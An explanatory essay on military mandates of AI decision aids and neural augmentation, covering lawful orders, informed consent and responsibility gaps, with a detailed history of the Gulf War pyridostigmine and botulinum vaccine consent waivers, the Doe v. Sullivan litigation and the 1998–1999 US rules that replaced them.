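# Consent and responsibility when militaries mandate AI decision aids or neural augmentation

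## Orders, consent and what is being mandated

A military mandate is a requirement to use or accept something. It may come as a direct order, as a condition of a post, or through the removal of alternatives. Armed forces have long mandated weapons, vaccines and protective drugs. AI decision aids and neural augmentation are newer but raise the same issues. An AI decision aid is software that sorts data, nominates targets or proposes actions for a person to approve. Neural augmentation means changing or reading a healthy person's brain activity to improve performance, using drugs, stimulation, wearable sensors or implants.

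Mandating AI decision aids or neural augmentation raises the questions of whom an armed force may compel to accept such a system and who is accountable when it errs, both to people wrongly attacked and to the service member who had to use it. The answers depend on some older ideas about orders, consent and responsibility, and the best-documented rules on all three are American.

### Lawful orders

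A service member must obey a lawful order, meaning one that serves a military purpose and breaks no law, or face punishment. In the United States, the main offence of disobedience falls under Article 90 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal code of the armed forces. Under the United States Code's *Art. 90. Willfully disobeying superior commissioned officer* (2024), a court-martial (a military criminal court) can impose death for the offence in time of war, and any lesser punishment at other times. *UCMJ Article 90*, a guide by the defence law firm Crisp and Associates, lists the peacetime maximum as dishonourable discharge, forfeiture of all pay and five years' confinement.

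Prosecutors must prove that the accused received a lawful command from someone they knew to be a superior commissioned officer, and willfully disobeyed it. A court may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, which gives the government an advantage. Another defence firm, Bilecki Law Group, explains that this inference does not cover a patently illegal order, such as an order to commit a crime, and that the military judge decides whether an order is lawful. Crisp and Associates add that an order must relate to military duty and must not conflict with the service member's statutory or constitutional rights. A soldier who refuses an order must therefore do so before knowing whether a judge will find it lawful.

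A requirement to use new software will more often come in a regulation for everyone than in one officer's command to one soldier. Refusal is a crime in both cases, but the charge differs. Article 90 applies only to an order directed specifically to a subordinate, according to the legal publication Lawfare, while disobeying a general order or regulation falls under Article 92.

### Informed consent

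Informed consent is agreement to an intervention by a person who understands its risks and can refuse without penalty. Its most famous statement is the Nuremberg Code, a list of ten requirements for experiments on people. LSU Law Center's *The Nuremberg Code* traces the list to United States v. Karl Brandt, the Nuremberg trial of Brandt and others for crimes against humanity. The list begins, "The voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential." The subject must have legal capacity, be free to choose without force, deceit or duress, and know enough to make an informed decision. An order backed by the threat of court-martial is a form of duress, so a soldier who joins an experiment because an officer commanded it has not consented in this sense, however good the briefing was.

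The working rule for American research is the Common Rule. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued it on June 18, 1991, and 15 other agencies joined in adopting it, according to the Federal Register's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2024). The rule covers research that a participating federal agency conducts or supports, and the Department of Defense is one of those agencies. A committee called an institutional review board must normally approve a study before it begins. The current requirements for consent appear in HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). In outline, the investigator must:

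- obtain consent before involving the subject, in understandable language, with time to consider and with as little coercion or undue influence as possible;
- explain the purpose, the expected duration and the procedures, and identify which procedures are experimental;
- describe the foreseeable risks, the expected benefits and any alternative treatment that might suit the subject better;
- explain how far the records will stay confidential and whom to contact about an injury;
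- explain, if the risk is more than minimal, whether compensation or medical treatment is available for injuries;
- make clear that taking part is voluntary, and that a subject who refuses or drops out will face no punishment and will keep any benefits that were due anyway.

A consent form may not ask the subject to waive legal rights or to release the institution from liability for negligence.

The Common Rule has exceptions that the Nuremberg text lacks. A review board may waive consent if, among other conditions, the study carries no more than minimal risk and could not practicably be done without the waiver. A department head may waive parts of the rule for particular research if the substitute procedures follow the Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of research ethics. Boards must also ensure that studies include extra safeguards for people vulnerable to coercion. The rule's examples are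 children, prisoners, people with impaired decision-making capacity and people at an economic or educational disadvantage. Soldiers are not among the examples, although they live under stricter discipline than most adults.

An officer can order a soldier to assault a defended position but not to join a drug trial. The legal reason is a federal statute, section 980 of title 10, which the Military Health System's *Consent Checklist* (2015) reproduces for researchers. It bars the Department of Defense from funding research on a human experimental subject without prior informed consent. The Secretary of Defense can waive the bar for a project that may directly benefit the subject and that advances a medical product the forces need. Without a waiver, an order to enrol would be unlawful because it would conflict with a right that Congress has granted.

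The moral difference between ordering soldiers into combat and ordering them into research lies in the purpose of the risk. A soldier in an assault bears a risk for the task that armies exist to perform, while a research subject bears one so that other people can learn something, and the investigator's interest in the result may conflict with the subject's interest in staying well. The argument is weaker for conscripts, who never agreed to the military task either. The distinction does not depend on the degree of danger, since many drug trials are far safer than a patrol. Because it depends on purpose, an institution that finds consent inconvenient has a reason to avoid calling its activity research.

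### Research, treatment and equipment

A headset that passes a weak current through the scalp falls under different rules depending on why a soldier is wearing it. Scientists may be studying whether it speeds up marksmanship training, a doctor may have prescribed it for post-traumatic stress disorder, or a brigade may have issued it along with the helmet.

The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", which can include testing and evaluation. A trial that compares analysts' errors with and without an AI aid would seem to fit, with the analysts as its subjects. However, authorised operational activities in support of defence are among the activities the rule does not count as research, and under the HHS text each agency determines which activities qualify. An agency could therefore remove the consent requirement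 from the same trial by deciding that it is an operational activity. The services have begun to treat AI as a matter for research ethics. The Department of the Air Force's *Protection of Human Subjects and Adherence to Ethical Standards* (2024), its version of the Pentagon's research instruction, gained a section on artificial intelligence. The Pentagon changed the parent instruction again, effective July 25, 2025, according to Michigan State University's *MSU HRPP Manual Section 2-2-A*.

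Medical treatment is meant to benefit the patient's health. An earlier Department of Defense directive on research did not cover accepted medical practice, even when the doctor used an investigational product, meaning a drug, vaccine or device that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not approved for that use. Drug law still applies, and the FDA normally requires informed consent for an investigational drug but not for an approved one. Approval covers only a particular use, so a familiar medicine can become investigational when an army issues it for a new purpose. Commanders have more freedom with approved products. They can order a vaccination, for example, because keeping a force fit to fight is a military purpose.

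Militaries can issue equipment such as rifles, radios and map displays without anyone's consent. Before issue, engineers test equipment for safety and reliability, and lawyers review whether new weapons are lawful. These checks may protect the user and the people a weapon is used against, but they give the soldier no right to decline. AI decision aids enter service as equipment, while stimulants are drugs. Brain devices can be treated like either, and that choice largely determines whether the wearer has a say.

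### The technologies

Militaries use AI decision aids mainly to process more data than human analysts can read. Maven, which US forces use, is a prominent example. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes aids that flag relevant information, forecast events such as enemy troop movements, and recommend actions or targets. An aid might nominate a person because their pattern of life resembles those of known suspects. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target with no further human input, so a false identification can kill directly. With a decision aid, a false output causes harm only if a person accepts it and acts on it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, weakens this protection.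 Some systems can also operate on either side of this distinction. The Patriot missile system, for example, has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages by itself.

Stimulant drugs are the oldest form of neural augmentation and the simplest to issue. Amphetamines and modafinil keep tired people awake and attentive for some hours, and air forces have given them to crews on long missions. The FDA has approved both for medical conditions such as narcolepsy, but not for ordinary fatigue in healthy people. The effect wears off, but the drugs can disturb sleep and raise the heart rate, and amphetamines carry a risk of dependence.

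Brain stimulation alters the activity of nerve cells by delivering energy to them. Mantellassi and Madziwa (2025), in *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain*, a primer from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, list electrical, magnetic and ultrasound methods that work from outside the skull, and deep brain stimulation, which requires implanted electrodes. Militaries hope these techniques will improve alertness, concentration and memory, and help people learn skills faster. Doctors are interested in the same techniques for treating conditions such as post-traumatic stress, which is one reason treatment and enhancement are hard to separate.

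Wearable brain sensors record brain activity without altering it. The usual method is electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up the brain's electrical currents. Companies already sell EEG headbands to consumers for focus and meditation. A commander could in principle learn that a soldier's attention was fading and order rest or a change of task. The physical risk is small, and the main concern is that the data could expose a soldier to surveillance or to discrimination in assignments, as Mantellassi and Madziwa warn. More precise scanners remain expensive and hard to carry, which limits their use in the field.

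Implants are the most demanding kind of brain interface, a device that reads signals from the brain, sends signals to it, or both. Their electrodes sit in the brain, on its surface, or in a blood vessel close to it. Unlike everything else on this list, an implant cannot be handed back at the end of a shift. Implants can give paralysed patients control of a computer or a prosthetic limb. For healthy soldiers, the most discussed use is steering uncrewed vehicles by neural command. Using an implant to control a soldier's behaviour remotely remains speculative. Military neurotechnology as a whole is at a very early stage, and much of the work is still in laboratories in a few countries.

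### Degrees of compulsion

Compulsion comes in degrees, with free choice at one end. For example, an officer buys an EEG headband to practise concentration, and no superior has any interest in whether the officer wears it.

Making something a condition of a post puts more pressure on service members than merely offering it. Suppose an air force assigns its longest missions only to pilots who agree to carry stimulants. A pilot who declines faces no charge but loses the missions and perhaps the promotion that goes with them. It is debatable whether that pilot was free to refuse. The Common Rule protects research subjects against losing benefits to which they are "otherwise entitled", but a pilot is not obviously entitled to a particular mission.

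A mandate is harder to see when it comes from the loss of alternatives. For example, a headquarters might introduce an AI aid as an option, then stop maintaining the older files and cut the analysts who knew how to work from them. After a year, nobody could do the job without the software. Because no officer ordered its use, a judge would have no single order to test for lawfulness.

A direct order is the strongest form of mandate. In the 1991 Gulf War, US commanders ordered troops to take tablets against nerve gas, although the FDA had not approved the tablets for that purpose. They did so under a waiver of the consent requirement, which the FDA had made possible in December 1990.

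### Four senses of responsibility

"Responsible" has several senses, and when a machine takes part in a decision, a person can be responsible in one sense but not another. For example, an AI aid might mark a house as an enemy command post. An analyst then approves the house as a target, a commander authorises the strike, and a pilot drops the bomb, killing a family.

Responsibility can mean causing the harm. The software, the analyst, the commander and the pilot all contributed to the deaths, and perhaps an engineer who trained the software on poor data did too. A machine can be responsible in this sense, but that does not settle whether punishment or an apology is due.

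Responsibility can also mean having a duty. Armed forces assign duties in advance, and someone in this chain had the job of verifying that the house was a military target. That duty exists whether or not anything goes wrong, and it does not pass to the software when the software does most of the verification.

A person who causes harm or fails in a duty normally deserves blame only if they knew, or should have known, that something was wrong and had a real chance to act differently. An analyst who has twenty seconds per target and cannot see the underlying data may have caused deaths and failed in a duty without deserving much blame. If the same is true of everyone else involved, the result is a responsibility gap, in which a machine has contributed to a wrong but no person meets the conditions for blame.

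A government can owe a remedy even when no one is guilty. For example, it can owe compensation to a family after an honest mistake, or medical care to a soldier injured by a carefully tested headset.

A mandate does not change the causal chain, but it tends to reduce the blame that the user deserves and increase the share of those who imposed the tool, particularly if they knew its faults. It also strengthens the user's claim to a remedy, since the user could not avoid the risk by refusing. Mantellassi and Madziwa note that with brain interfaces, machine inputs may reach an operator below the level of awareness, so that the operator can no longer tell them from his or her own thoughts. This also makes blame harder to assign, because blame presupposes that the choice was the person's own, and even the operator could not say whether it was.

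## How US troops were given unapproved drugs without consent in the Gulf War

Iraq invaded Kuwait on August 2, 1990, and the United States began sending troops to Saudi Arabia in Operation Desert Shield. Iraq had already used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish civilians, so the Pentagon had to plan for nerve gas. It also prepared for botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison that paralyses the muscles, including those needed for breathing. The Pentagon preferred to protect troops against each threat with a product that the FDA had not approved for that use. By early January 1991, the FDA had changed its regulations and allowed the Pentagon to give troops both products without their informed consent.

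The evidence for a chemical threat was much better than for a biological one. Brigadier General Robert Belihar, the senior medical adviser to the American commander in the Gulf, told the Presidential Advisory Committee on Gulf War Veterans' Illnesses (*Public Meeting*, 1996) that intelligence pointed to chemical weapons as the real danger. Analysts knew that Iraq was researching botulinum and anthrax, but had no reports that it had weaponized either. US forces also lacked biological detectors, so the first sign of a biological attack might have been sick soldiers.

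### The tablets and the vaccine

Nerve agents kill by disabling acetylcholinesterase, an enzyme that stops nerves from stimulating muscles without pause. Soldiers take pyridostigmine bromide (PB) tablets before an attack. PB binds to some of the enzyme, which shields that portion from the nerve agent, and releases it after a few hours. PB works only if the soldier also injects two approved antidotes, atropine and pralidoxime, after exposure. It matters most against soman, a nerve agent that binds permanently to the enzyme within minutes, before pralidoxime can dislodge it.

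Doctors knew a good deal about the drug's safety. The FDA had approved it in 1955 for myasthenia gravis, a muscle-weakening disease. Randolph Wykoff, an FDA associate commissioner, testified in 1998 about the Department of Defense's drug and vaccine programme that these patients take up to 1,500 milligrams a day for many years. The troops were to take 90 milligrams a day for at most seven days. The Pentagon had also studied the drug in healthy soldiers since 1984 without reporting serious reactions, although cramps, nausea, diarrhoea and dimmed vision were known side effects.

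Evidence that PB would save people from soman came only from animals, because it would have been unethical to expose people to soman as a test. In monkeys, PB followed by the two antidotes greatly raised the lethal dose of soman.

The pentavalent botulinum toxoid vaccine protects against five types of the toxin. Laboratory workers at risk of exposure had received it for over 20 years, and more than 3,400 people received the initial series of three injections through a federal programme between 1970 and 1996. Natural botulism is too rare for a field trial, so the evidence of benefit was again indirect. Both products were familiar, but the Pentagon proposed to give them to healthy people who might never face the danger.

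### The argument that it was treatment

Two laws restricted giving troops unapproved drugs without their consent. Section 980 banned research without consent, and in 1990 the Secretary of Defense could not yet waive it. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which the FDA enforces, required consent for any use of an investigational drug, even as treatment, unless the experts giving the drug deemed consent "not feasible" or contrary to the recipient's best interests. The Pentagon argued that section 980 did not apply because it was planning treatment, not research. It also asked the FDA to broaden the meaning of "not feasible" so that the Act's exception would apply.

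*The History of the Interim Rule*, a chapter of a study by the research organisation RAND, reconstructs the negotiations from minutes and memos. On August 30, Pentagon representatives told the FDA that they could not meet the consent requirement for units in or near armed conflict, and asked for immediate relief. FDA officials saw two options. The quickest was to export the drugs for use abroad, because the rules for exported drugs did not require consent. Vaccinating troops before they left home would require changing the consent regulations. The officials also asked who would make the decision if the FDA objected to a product that the Pentagon wanted to use, but the meeting did not settle this.

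The two sides met again on September 14 and discussed section 980. In a memo setting out the Pentagon's position, its assistant general counsel, Gilliat, argued that troops would receive the drugs for protection against attack, not for research, and that no alternative existed. Gilliat added that researchers had already studied the products extensively.

The law classed the products as investigational, which seems to imply an investigation. Gilliat replied that the FDA already let doctors treat some seriously ill people, including patients with HIV, with investigational drugs outside clinical trials, so a product could be investigational in law while its use was treatment. The memo also cited the history of the ban, which Congress first enacted in 1972 without soldiers under chemical attack in mind. The abuses that Senator Edward Kennedy described at the time included the Public Health Service's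 syphilis study in Alabama and brain surgery on prisoners.

Gilliat's argument fits the usual moral distinction between research and other risks, which depends on the risk's purpose. The comparison with HIV patients is weaker because those patients were already ill, and the FDA's treatment rules still required their consent unless obtaining it was not feasible. The comparison shows that giving an investigational drug can be treatment, but not that anyone may make it compulsory. The FDA did not want the Pentagon to rely on the treatment rules and instead promised a new regulation on consent.

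### How a possible refusal made consent "not feasible"

Enrique Mendez, the Assistant Secretary of Defense for Health Affairs, sent the formal request on October 30. The FDA's *Informed Consent for Human Drugs and Biologics* (1990), which announced the new regulation, includes his full letter. Mendez accepted informed consent for all peacetime uses, but wrote that "military combat is different." He argued that a commander could not excuse soldiers from a mission because they had refused a protective drug. Sending them into danger without protection, he said, would be wrong militarily and ethically, and could endanger the rest of the unit. He concluded that doctors should be able to deem consent not feasible when combat required a treatment for a whole group, regardless of individual preferences.

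The FDA issued the regulation on December 21. It became known as the Interim Rule because it took effect at once, with public comment to follow. The rule let the FDA commissioner grant a consent waiver, a formal decision that an investigational product may be given without the recipient's informed consent, on these conditions:

- the Pentagon had to request the waiver for a specific product and a specific operation involving combat or the immediate threat of it;
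- the responsible doctors had to explain in writing why the mission, the individual's health and the safety of others required the treatment regardless of personal preference;
- an institutional review board had to approve the use of the product without consent;
- the commissioner had to find that no satisfactory alternative existed and that withholding the product would be contrary to the best interests of the troops;
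- the commissioner also had to consider the evidence of safety and effectiveness, the setting, the disease, and the information that recipients would get.

A waiver lapsed after a year or at the end of the operation, whichever came first, although the Pentagon could ask to renew it.

The new rule changed the meaning of "not feasible" more than the list of conditions suggests. Under the previous regulation, a doctor could dispense with consent only if the patient's life was in danger, the patient could not communicate or give legally effective consent, there was no time to reach a legal representative, and no approved treatment was as likely to save the patient. An unconscious casualty might meet these conditions, but a soldier waiting in a tent in Saudi Arabia would not, because that soldier could read a leaflet and give an answer. The new rule treated consent as not feasible because soldiers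 might refuse and so jeopardise the mission. The FDA later stated this premise openly in a 1997 request for comments, which RAND discusses in another chapter, *The Interim Rule and Its Alternatives*.

The new test let the Pentagon override wishes it could easily have learned, whereas the old one let doctors act when they could not learn a patient's wishes. The new test also has no obvious limit, since refusal is inconvenient for almost any order a commander has reason to give. The waiver was therefore really limited by its other conditions, especially combat, the lack of an alternative and approval from outside the military.

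The requirement to serve the troops' best interests protected them less than it seemed to. The FDA reasoned that soldiers might have to go into combat, so letting them decline the only available protection would be against their interests. This is true if one takes the order to fight as given, but it meant the military was justifying overriding the soldiers' choice by citing a danger it was sending them into. The FDA answered that the power to expose troops to danger carries a duty to protect them.

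### What the troops received

According to Wykoff, the FDA granted the vaccine waiver on December 31 and the PB waiver on January 8, nine days before the air war began. FDA reviewers judged PB the only potentially useful pretreatment against nerve agents, but admitted they were not fully certain it would work in people. They also objected that Army manuals implied human studies had proved it worked, and the Pentagon added an information sheet saying that the evidence came from animals. FDA Commissioner David Kessler approved the PB waiver based on the Pentagon's promise to inform all military personnel of the risks and benefits.

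Units gave out PB in packs of 21 tablets, a week's supply at one every eight hours. Army guidance from August 1990 had made corps or division commanders responsible for starting and stopping the tablets. It called for a review after three days and advised against continuing beyond 21 days without a thorough evaluation. But local unit commanders gave the order instead, so use varied from unit to unit. Belihar defended these local decisions to the Presidential Advisory Committee on Gulf War Veterans' Illnesses, arguing that nobody can coordinate such a decision through several headquarters in the middle of a battle. Belihar took neither PB nor the botulinum vaccine, saying that the chemical threat had receded quickly and that others needed the vaccine more.

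Nobody knows exactly how many people took PB, because soldiers took the tablets themselves and medics did not record it. RAND puts the number at more than 250,000. Wolfe's *Statement on Petition to Repeal DOD/FDA Regulation*, a criticism from the consumer group Public Citizen, cites Senate hearings and says that 400,000 of the 600,000 people who received the tablets took them. In 1994 a Pentagon advisory board reported that nearly all US troops had received PB, which later proved wrong.

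The best information on short-term effects comes from a survey of the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which told 41,650 soldiers to take PB. About 34,000 reportedly took it for six or seven days, and around half had side effects, most of them tolerable. The corps recorded 483 medical visits because of the drug, roughly one for every 86 soldiers told to take it, including 313 for stomach and bowel trouble and 150 for urinary problems. The survey suggests that PB rarely put soldiers out of action at this dose, but it did not follow the soldiers long enough to show whether any harm lasted.

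The vaccine, unlike the tablets, was officially voluntary in the Gulf. Belihar explained that Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had far too little for everyone and saw no reason to make it mandatory. Under its policy, troops would read an information sheet and could decline without punishment. By the Pentagon's count, about 8,000 people received the vaccine, and some went into the ground war with only one or two of the three injections. The Pentagon later cited anecdotal reports that left it unclear whether every unit had followed the policy.

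Central Command's decision undermines the Pentagon's case for the vaccine waiver. The Pentagon had told the FDA that troops could not have a choice, but its commanders then gave them one. Nearly all the troops also went without the vaccine, although Mendez had written that sending soldiers unprotected into danger was indefensible. A reasonable reply is that the vaccine was so scarce that one more refusal made little difference, whereas PB was plentiful and chemical attack was more likely. But this means that the need for compulsion depended on supply and on the threat, and officials in Washington had not established either well enough before asking for the waiver.

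### Doe v. Sullivan

A soldier in Saudi Arabia, identified only as John Doe, sued with his wife on January 11, 1991. Their lawyers, from Public Citizen, argued that the Interim Rule went beyond the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, that section 980 prohibited the plan, and that forcing unapproved drugs on soldiers violated the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking away a person's liberty without due process of law.

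Judge Stanley Harris dismissed *Doe v. Sullivan* on January 31, 1991, during the war (Harris, 1991). He ruled mainly that how to protect troops was a military decision that courts should not second-guess. He also explained why the couple would have lost anyway.

The plaintiffs argued that the Pentagon was either conducting research, which required consent under section 980, or using the drugs illegally, because the drug law allowed unapproved drugs only for "investigational use". Judge Harris answered that the FDA already recognised a category of treatment with investigational drugs. He took research to mean scientific investigation under controlled conditions. He considered the Pentagon's main purpose military, and did not think that collecting data on the results turned a strategic decision into research.

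The plaintiffs also pointed out that the military could have asked for consent. PB already came with instructions, and the Pentagon could have added a notice that the drug was unapproved and that soldiers had the right to refuse it. Harris held that "feasible" could reasonably mean practicable in combat, and that the FDA deserved deference in reading it that way. On the constitutional claim, he accepted the Pentagon's argument, almost as Mendez had put it, that excusing soldiers who refused could damage the mission, while sending them unprotected could endanger others and burden the medics.

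The couple appealed, but the war ended before the court of appeals heard the case in March 1991. In July, the court ruled two to one that it could still decide the dispute, because the rule remained in force and a waiver would probably end before any court could review it. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote the majority opinion in *John Doe v. Louis W. Sullivan* (Ginsburg, 1991). She also noted that neither the Pentagon's requests nor the FDA's decisions had to be public, so soldiers might learn of a waiver too late to challenge it. Clarence Thomas, who also later joined the Supreme Court, dissented. He argued that Doe was very unlikely to face the rule again, and would have ended the case for that reason without deciding whether the rule was lawful.

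Unlike Harris, the majority held that judges could decide whether Congress had authorised the regulation, because Doe was now challenging a civilian agency rather than a commander's order. Doe still lost on that question because Ginsburg found "not feasible" ambiguous and deferred to the FDA's interpretation. Courts then had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, and Doe's lawyer had conceded that the case would fail if the words were unclear. The Supreme Court ended this kind of deference in 2024, in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo, so a court today would have to decide for itself what the words mean.

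Ginsburg did not decide whether the drugs were treatment or research. She reasoned that Section 980 binds the Pentagon, not the FDA, and so could not invalidate an FDA rule. She added that an FDA rule could not give the Pentagon a power that a statute denied it. The argument that the drugs were treatment therefore rests only on the second line of reasoning in Harris's opinion.

The constitutional ruling was also narrow. Doe challenged the rule as a whole and so had to show that no possible use of it would be constitutional. Ginsburg considered its use in Desert Storm constitutional, which was enough to defeat the claim. She did not rule out that a future waiver might violate the Fifth Amendment.

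### Failures in information, records and follow-up

The waiver took away soldiers' right to refuse. In return, the government promised to inform them, keep records and watch for harm, but the Pentagon largely failed to do so. The FDA's *Letter from Department of Health and Human Services to Edward D. Martin* (1997), addressed to the Pentagon's acting health chief, gives the most detailed list of its failures.

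Kessler had granted the PB waiver on the understanding that all military personnel would get information about the drug. The Pentagon told the FDA that it had too little time to distribute the revised information sheets to hundreds of thousands of people before the war began. In a later Pentagon survey, 47 percent of respondents said they had received inadequate information. The Pentagon also admitted that medical staff had learned about PB's side effects, but that in most cases this information did not reach individual service members. Some troops therefore had symptoms without knowing that PB was the likely cause.

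The search for adverse reactions was also weak. After the war, the Army sent questionnaires to the commanders of its 42 hospitals in the Gulf and got 23 replies. It wanted to know how many people each hospital was responsible for, but most respondents counted only their medical staff. Two smaller surveys covered Army and Marine aviators. The FDA concluded that the Pentagon had not made the effort the agency expected.

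Records of the vaccine were even worse. The study protocol required medics to enter every dose in the recipient's permanent immunisation record. In 1997 the Army told the FDA that medics had made no such entries, because the identity of the vaccinated units was secret. Belihar said that Central Command had ordered coded entries, "vaccine A" for anthrax and "vaccine B" for botulinum. A pattern of vaccinations could have revealed which units would lead an attack, but coded entries would have kept a record without revealing this. RAND found that some immunisation cards carried the codes and others named the vaccine. The doses the Pentagon reported giving and returning did not add up to the number it had shipped.

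Central Command's decision to make the vaccine voluntary created a further legal problem. The waiver applied only if combat required the treatment regardless of personal preference. The FDA suggested that this condition might not have been met if troops could refuse, in which case the Pentagon would have needed documented consent from everyone who took the vaccine. The Pentagon could not produce any signed forms from the Gulf. As far as officials could reconstruct, Central Command did not tell the Pentagon about the change until the fighting was over.

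Lack of time explains some of this, but similar failures occurred in Bosnia in 1996, when the Army gave an investigational vaccine against tick-borne encephalitis to troops who consented. Auditors checked the permanent medical records of 588 recipients and found no entry for the vaccine in 141 of them. The FDA wrote that it had no confidence in the Pentagon's ability to meet its obligations when using investigational products to protect deployed troops.

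### Pyridostigmine and Gulf War illness

Many veterans came home with lasting fatigue, pain, and trouble with memory and concentration, a condition now called Gulf War illness. PB was an early suspected cause, especially in combination with the insect repellent DEET and with pesticides, some of which act on the same enzyme as PB. Public Citizen cited studies in which PB and pesticides were more toxic together than separately.

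Epidemiologists have since found an association between PB and the illness in some veterans. In a 2012 study, Lea Steele and colleagues compared 144 veterans who had the illness with 160 who did not. Among those who had been in Iraq or Kuwait, the odds of illness were 3.5 times as high for veterans who reported taking PB (95 percent confidence interval 1.7 to 7.4). Among those who had stayed in support areas, the illness was linked to pesticides instead. In a 2022 study of 508 ill and 508 healthy veterans, Robert Haley and colleagues found evidence linking the illness to low-level exposure to the nerve agent sarin. The association was stronger in people whose genes made them slower to break sarin down. Soldiers under threat of nerve gas were also the most likely to take PB, so the two possible causes are hard to separate.

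Expert reviews have disagreed about whether PB caused lasting harm. The Institute of Medicine concluded in 2000 that the evidence was insufficient to say whether PB had long-term effects. In 2008 a federal advisory committee judged that PB and pesticides were causes of Gulf War illness, and estimated that at least one in four of the Americans who served had it. Much of the uncertainty comes from the lack of records showing who took how many tablets. Researchers must rely on veterans' memories, and people who are ill may recall their exposures differently from people who are well. The presidential committee had warned in 1996 that there was little chance of ever getting reliable data on who received the products. A causal link with PB is plausible and has some support, but these studies cannot establish it or rule it out.

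### The dispute over the waiver

Several bioethicists, including George Annas, a health lawyer at Boston University, rejected the waiver on principle. They held that the Nuremberg Code allows no exception to the consent of a research subject, even in war. RAND replied in *The Interim Rule and Its Alternatives* that this position ignores the enemy's chemical weapons, which could have killed thousands of unprotected troops. Officials therefore had to weigh the risks of withholding the drugs as well as the risks of giving them. RAND also adopted the Pentagon's argument that giving the drugs was treatment, so a code about experiments did not apply.

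Civilian patients can refuse treatment, so calling the drugs treatment does not justify giving them without consent. The Pentagon answered that service members have never had the same freedom, and that long-standing regulations require them to accept care needed to preserve life or protect others. Those rules make most sense for approved products, because a regulator has found that their benefits outweigh their risks for a particular use. Soldiers who must take an unapproved product don't have that assurance and can't judge for themselves whether to take it.

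In its defence, the Pentagon sought outside review. RAND points out that the Pentagon could have claimed that drug law was never meant for chemical warfare and issued its own regulations, but it went to a civilian agency and accepted conditions. An Army ethics board also considered each product. RAND thought such a board was better placed than outsiders to understand the danger of going without the drugs, but critics saw a conflict of interest because the board belonged to the institution that wanted the waiver.

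Wolfe attacked the Pentagon over the information it gave outside reviewers. In August 1990, Army researchers had reported at a scientific meeting that PB reduced protection against the nerve agent VX in animals. A second Army paper found that PB might weaken the antidotes against both VX and sarin. The Pentagon's waiver request mentioned the benefit against soman but not these results, and the FDA's approval covered nerve agents in general. Iraq was known to have sarin, so if the animal results held for people, the tablets could have made some attacks deadlier.

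The second paper was not published in a journal until February 1991, so Wolfe had to infer that the Pentagon knew its findings before the waiver. The August presentation is better evidence because it came more than four months before the waiver. In 2003 the FDA approved PB for military use against soman. According to Relias Media's *New FDA Approvals*, this was the first approval under a rule that accepts animal evidence when human tests would be unethical. The approval supports the Pentagon's original belief about soman, but it is narrower than the claim the FDA had relied on when it granted the waiver.

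RAND treated most of the failures in the Gulf as problems of implementation that did not show the policy itself was wrong. That is a fair answer to the lost vaccination records, but not to Wolfe's charge, because the commissioner could not weigh evidence that the Pentagon had left out. When the FDA asked the public in 1997 whether to keep the rule, 119 of the 134 comments called for the agency to revoke it (FDA, *Human Drugs and Biologics*, 1999). Only the Pentagon and one academic physician wanted to keep it as it was. The FDA revoked the rule in October 1999, a year after Congress had given the power to waive consent to the president.

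## The rules that replaced the Gulf War waiver

Congress responded to the Gulf War waivers in two steps. In November 1997 it required the Pentagon to notify service members whenever it asked or ordered them to take an investigational drug, or an approved drug for an unapproved use. The notice could come up to 30 days after the first dose, and did not have to be in writing if that was impractical. In October 1998 Congress removed both exceptions and moved the power to waive consent from the FDA commissioner to the president. According to GulfLINK, the Pentagon's website on Gulf War illnesses, the change originated in an amendment by Senator Robert Byrd.

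### The president's waiver

Section 1107(f) of title 10 allows the president to waive consent. As first enacted, it required the president to determine in writing that obtaining consent was not feasible, was contrary to the service member's best interests, or was not in the interests of national security. The first two grounds came from existing drug law, while national security was a new, nonmedical ground.

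The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces § 1107* limits a waiver to a drug given in connection with "a particular military operation", so a president could not easily use one to vaccinate the whole force in peacetime. The Secretary of Defense must personally request the waiver. If the president agrees, the Secretary must send the decision and the reasons for it to the defence committees of Congress.

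The change made waivers harder to obtain and to hide. It also moved the final decision from a civilian regulator to the commander-in-chief of the forces that want the drug. A president is better placed than a regulator to judge how much a mission matters, but has less reason to be sceptical of the military's case.

President Bill Clinton added a procedure in Executive Order 13139, signed on September 30, 1999. The Secretary's request must estimate how likely the enemy is to use the weapon in question. The FDA then reviews the evidence for the drug, and the president's national security and science advisers write a joint opinion. However, the order creates no right that a soldier can enforce in court.

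### The safeguards in the 1999 rule

The FDA still had to write the criteria for the president to apply. Of the 134 public comments on the old rule, 119 had asked for its revocation, mostly on principle: 114 described informed consent as absolutely essential. Another complaint was practical: 15 commenters doubted that the Pentagon would meet its obligations even under a stricter rule. Congress had already decided that waivers could exist, so the FDA could only make the conditions tougher. Before a waiver, its 1999 rule requires that:

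- the Secretary of Defense certify that troops face a substantial risk of a deadly or seriously harmful exposure, that the evidence supports using the drug, and that no satisfactory alternative is available;
- the Secretary also certify that letting individuals refuse could significantly endanger them, their colleagues and the mission;
- an institutional review board, with at least three members from outside the federal government, approve both the use of the drug without consent and the information for troops;
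- the FDA conclude that the plan for using the drug may proceed;
- the Pentagon have a record system that can track the drug from the supplier to each recipient.

Once the president has granted a waiver, the Pentagon must:

- train medical staff and potential recipients before anyone takes the drug;
- give each person a written information sheet before the first dose, stating that the drug is investigational, why they are getting it and what side effects it may have;
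- enter both the drug and the notice in each person's medical records;
- follow up recipients' health and report any important change in circumstances to the FDA and the president;
- publish a notice of the waiver as soon as practicable, subject to the rules on classified information;
- keep working towards full approval of the drug;
- stop after a year at most, unless the president renews the waiver.

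Most of these conditions address a particular failure in the Gulf. For example, the FDA learned after the war that one military review board had recommended giving the botulinum vaccine only with informed consent, and that a different military board had then approved it without consent. The FDA could not establish whether the second board knew what the first had concluded. In response, the rules now require outside members on the review board and require that the Secretary receive the minutes of its meetings.

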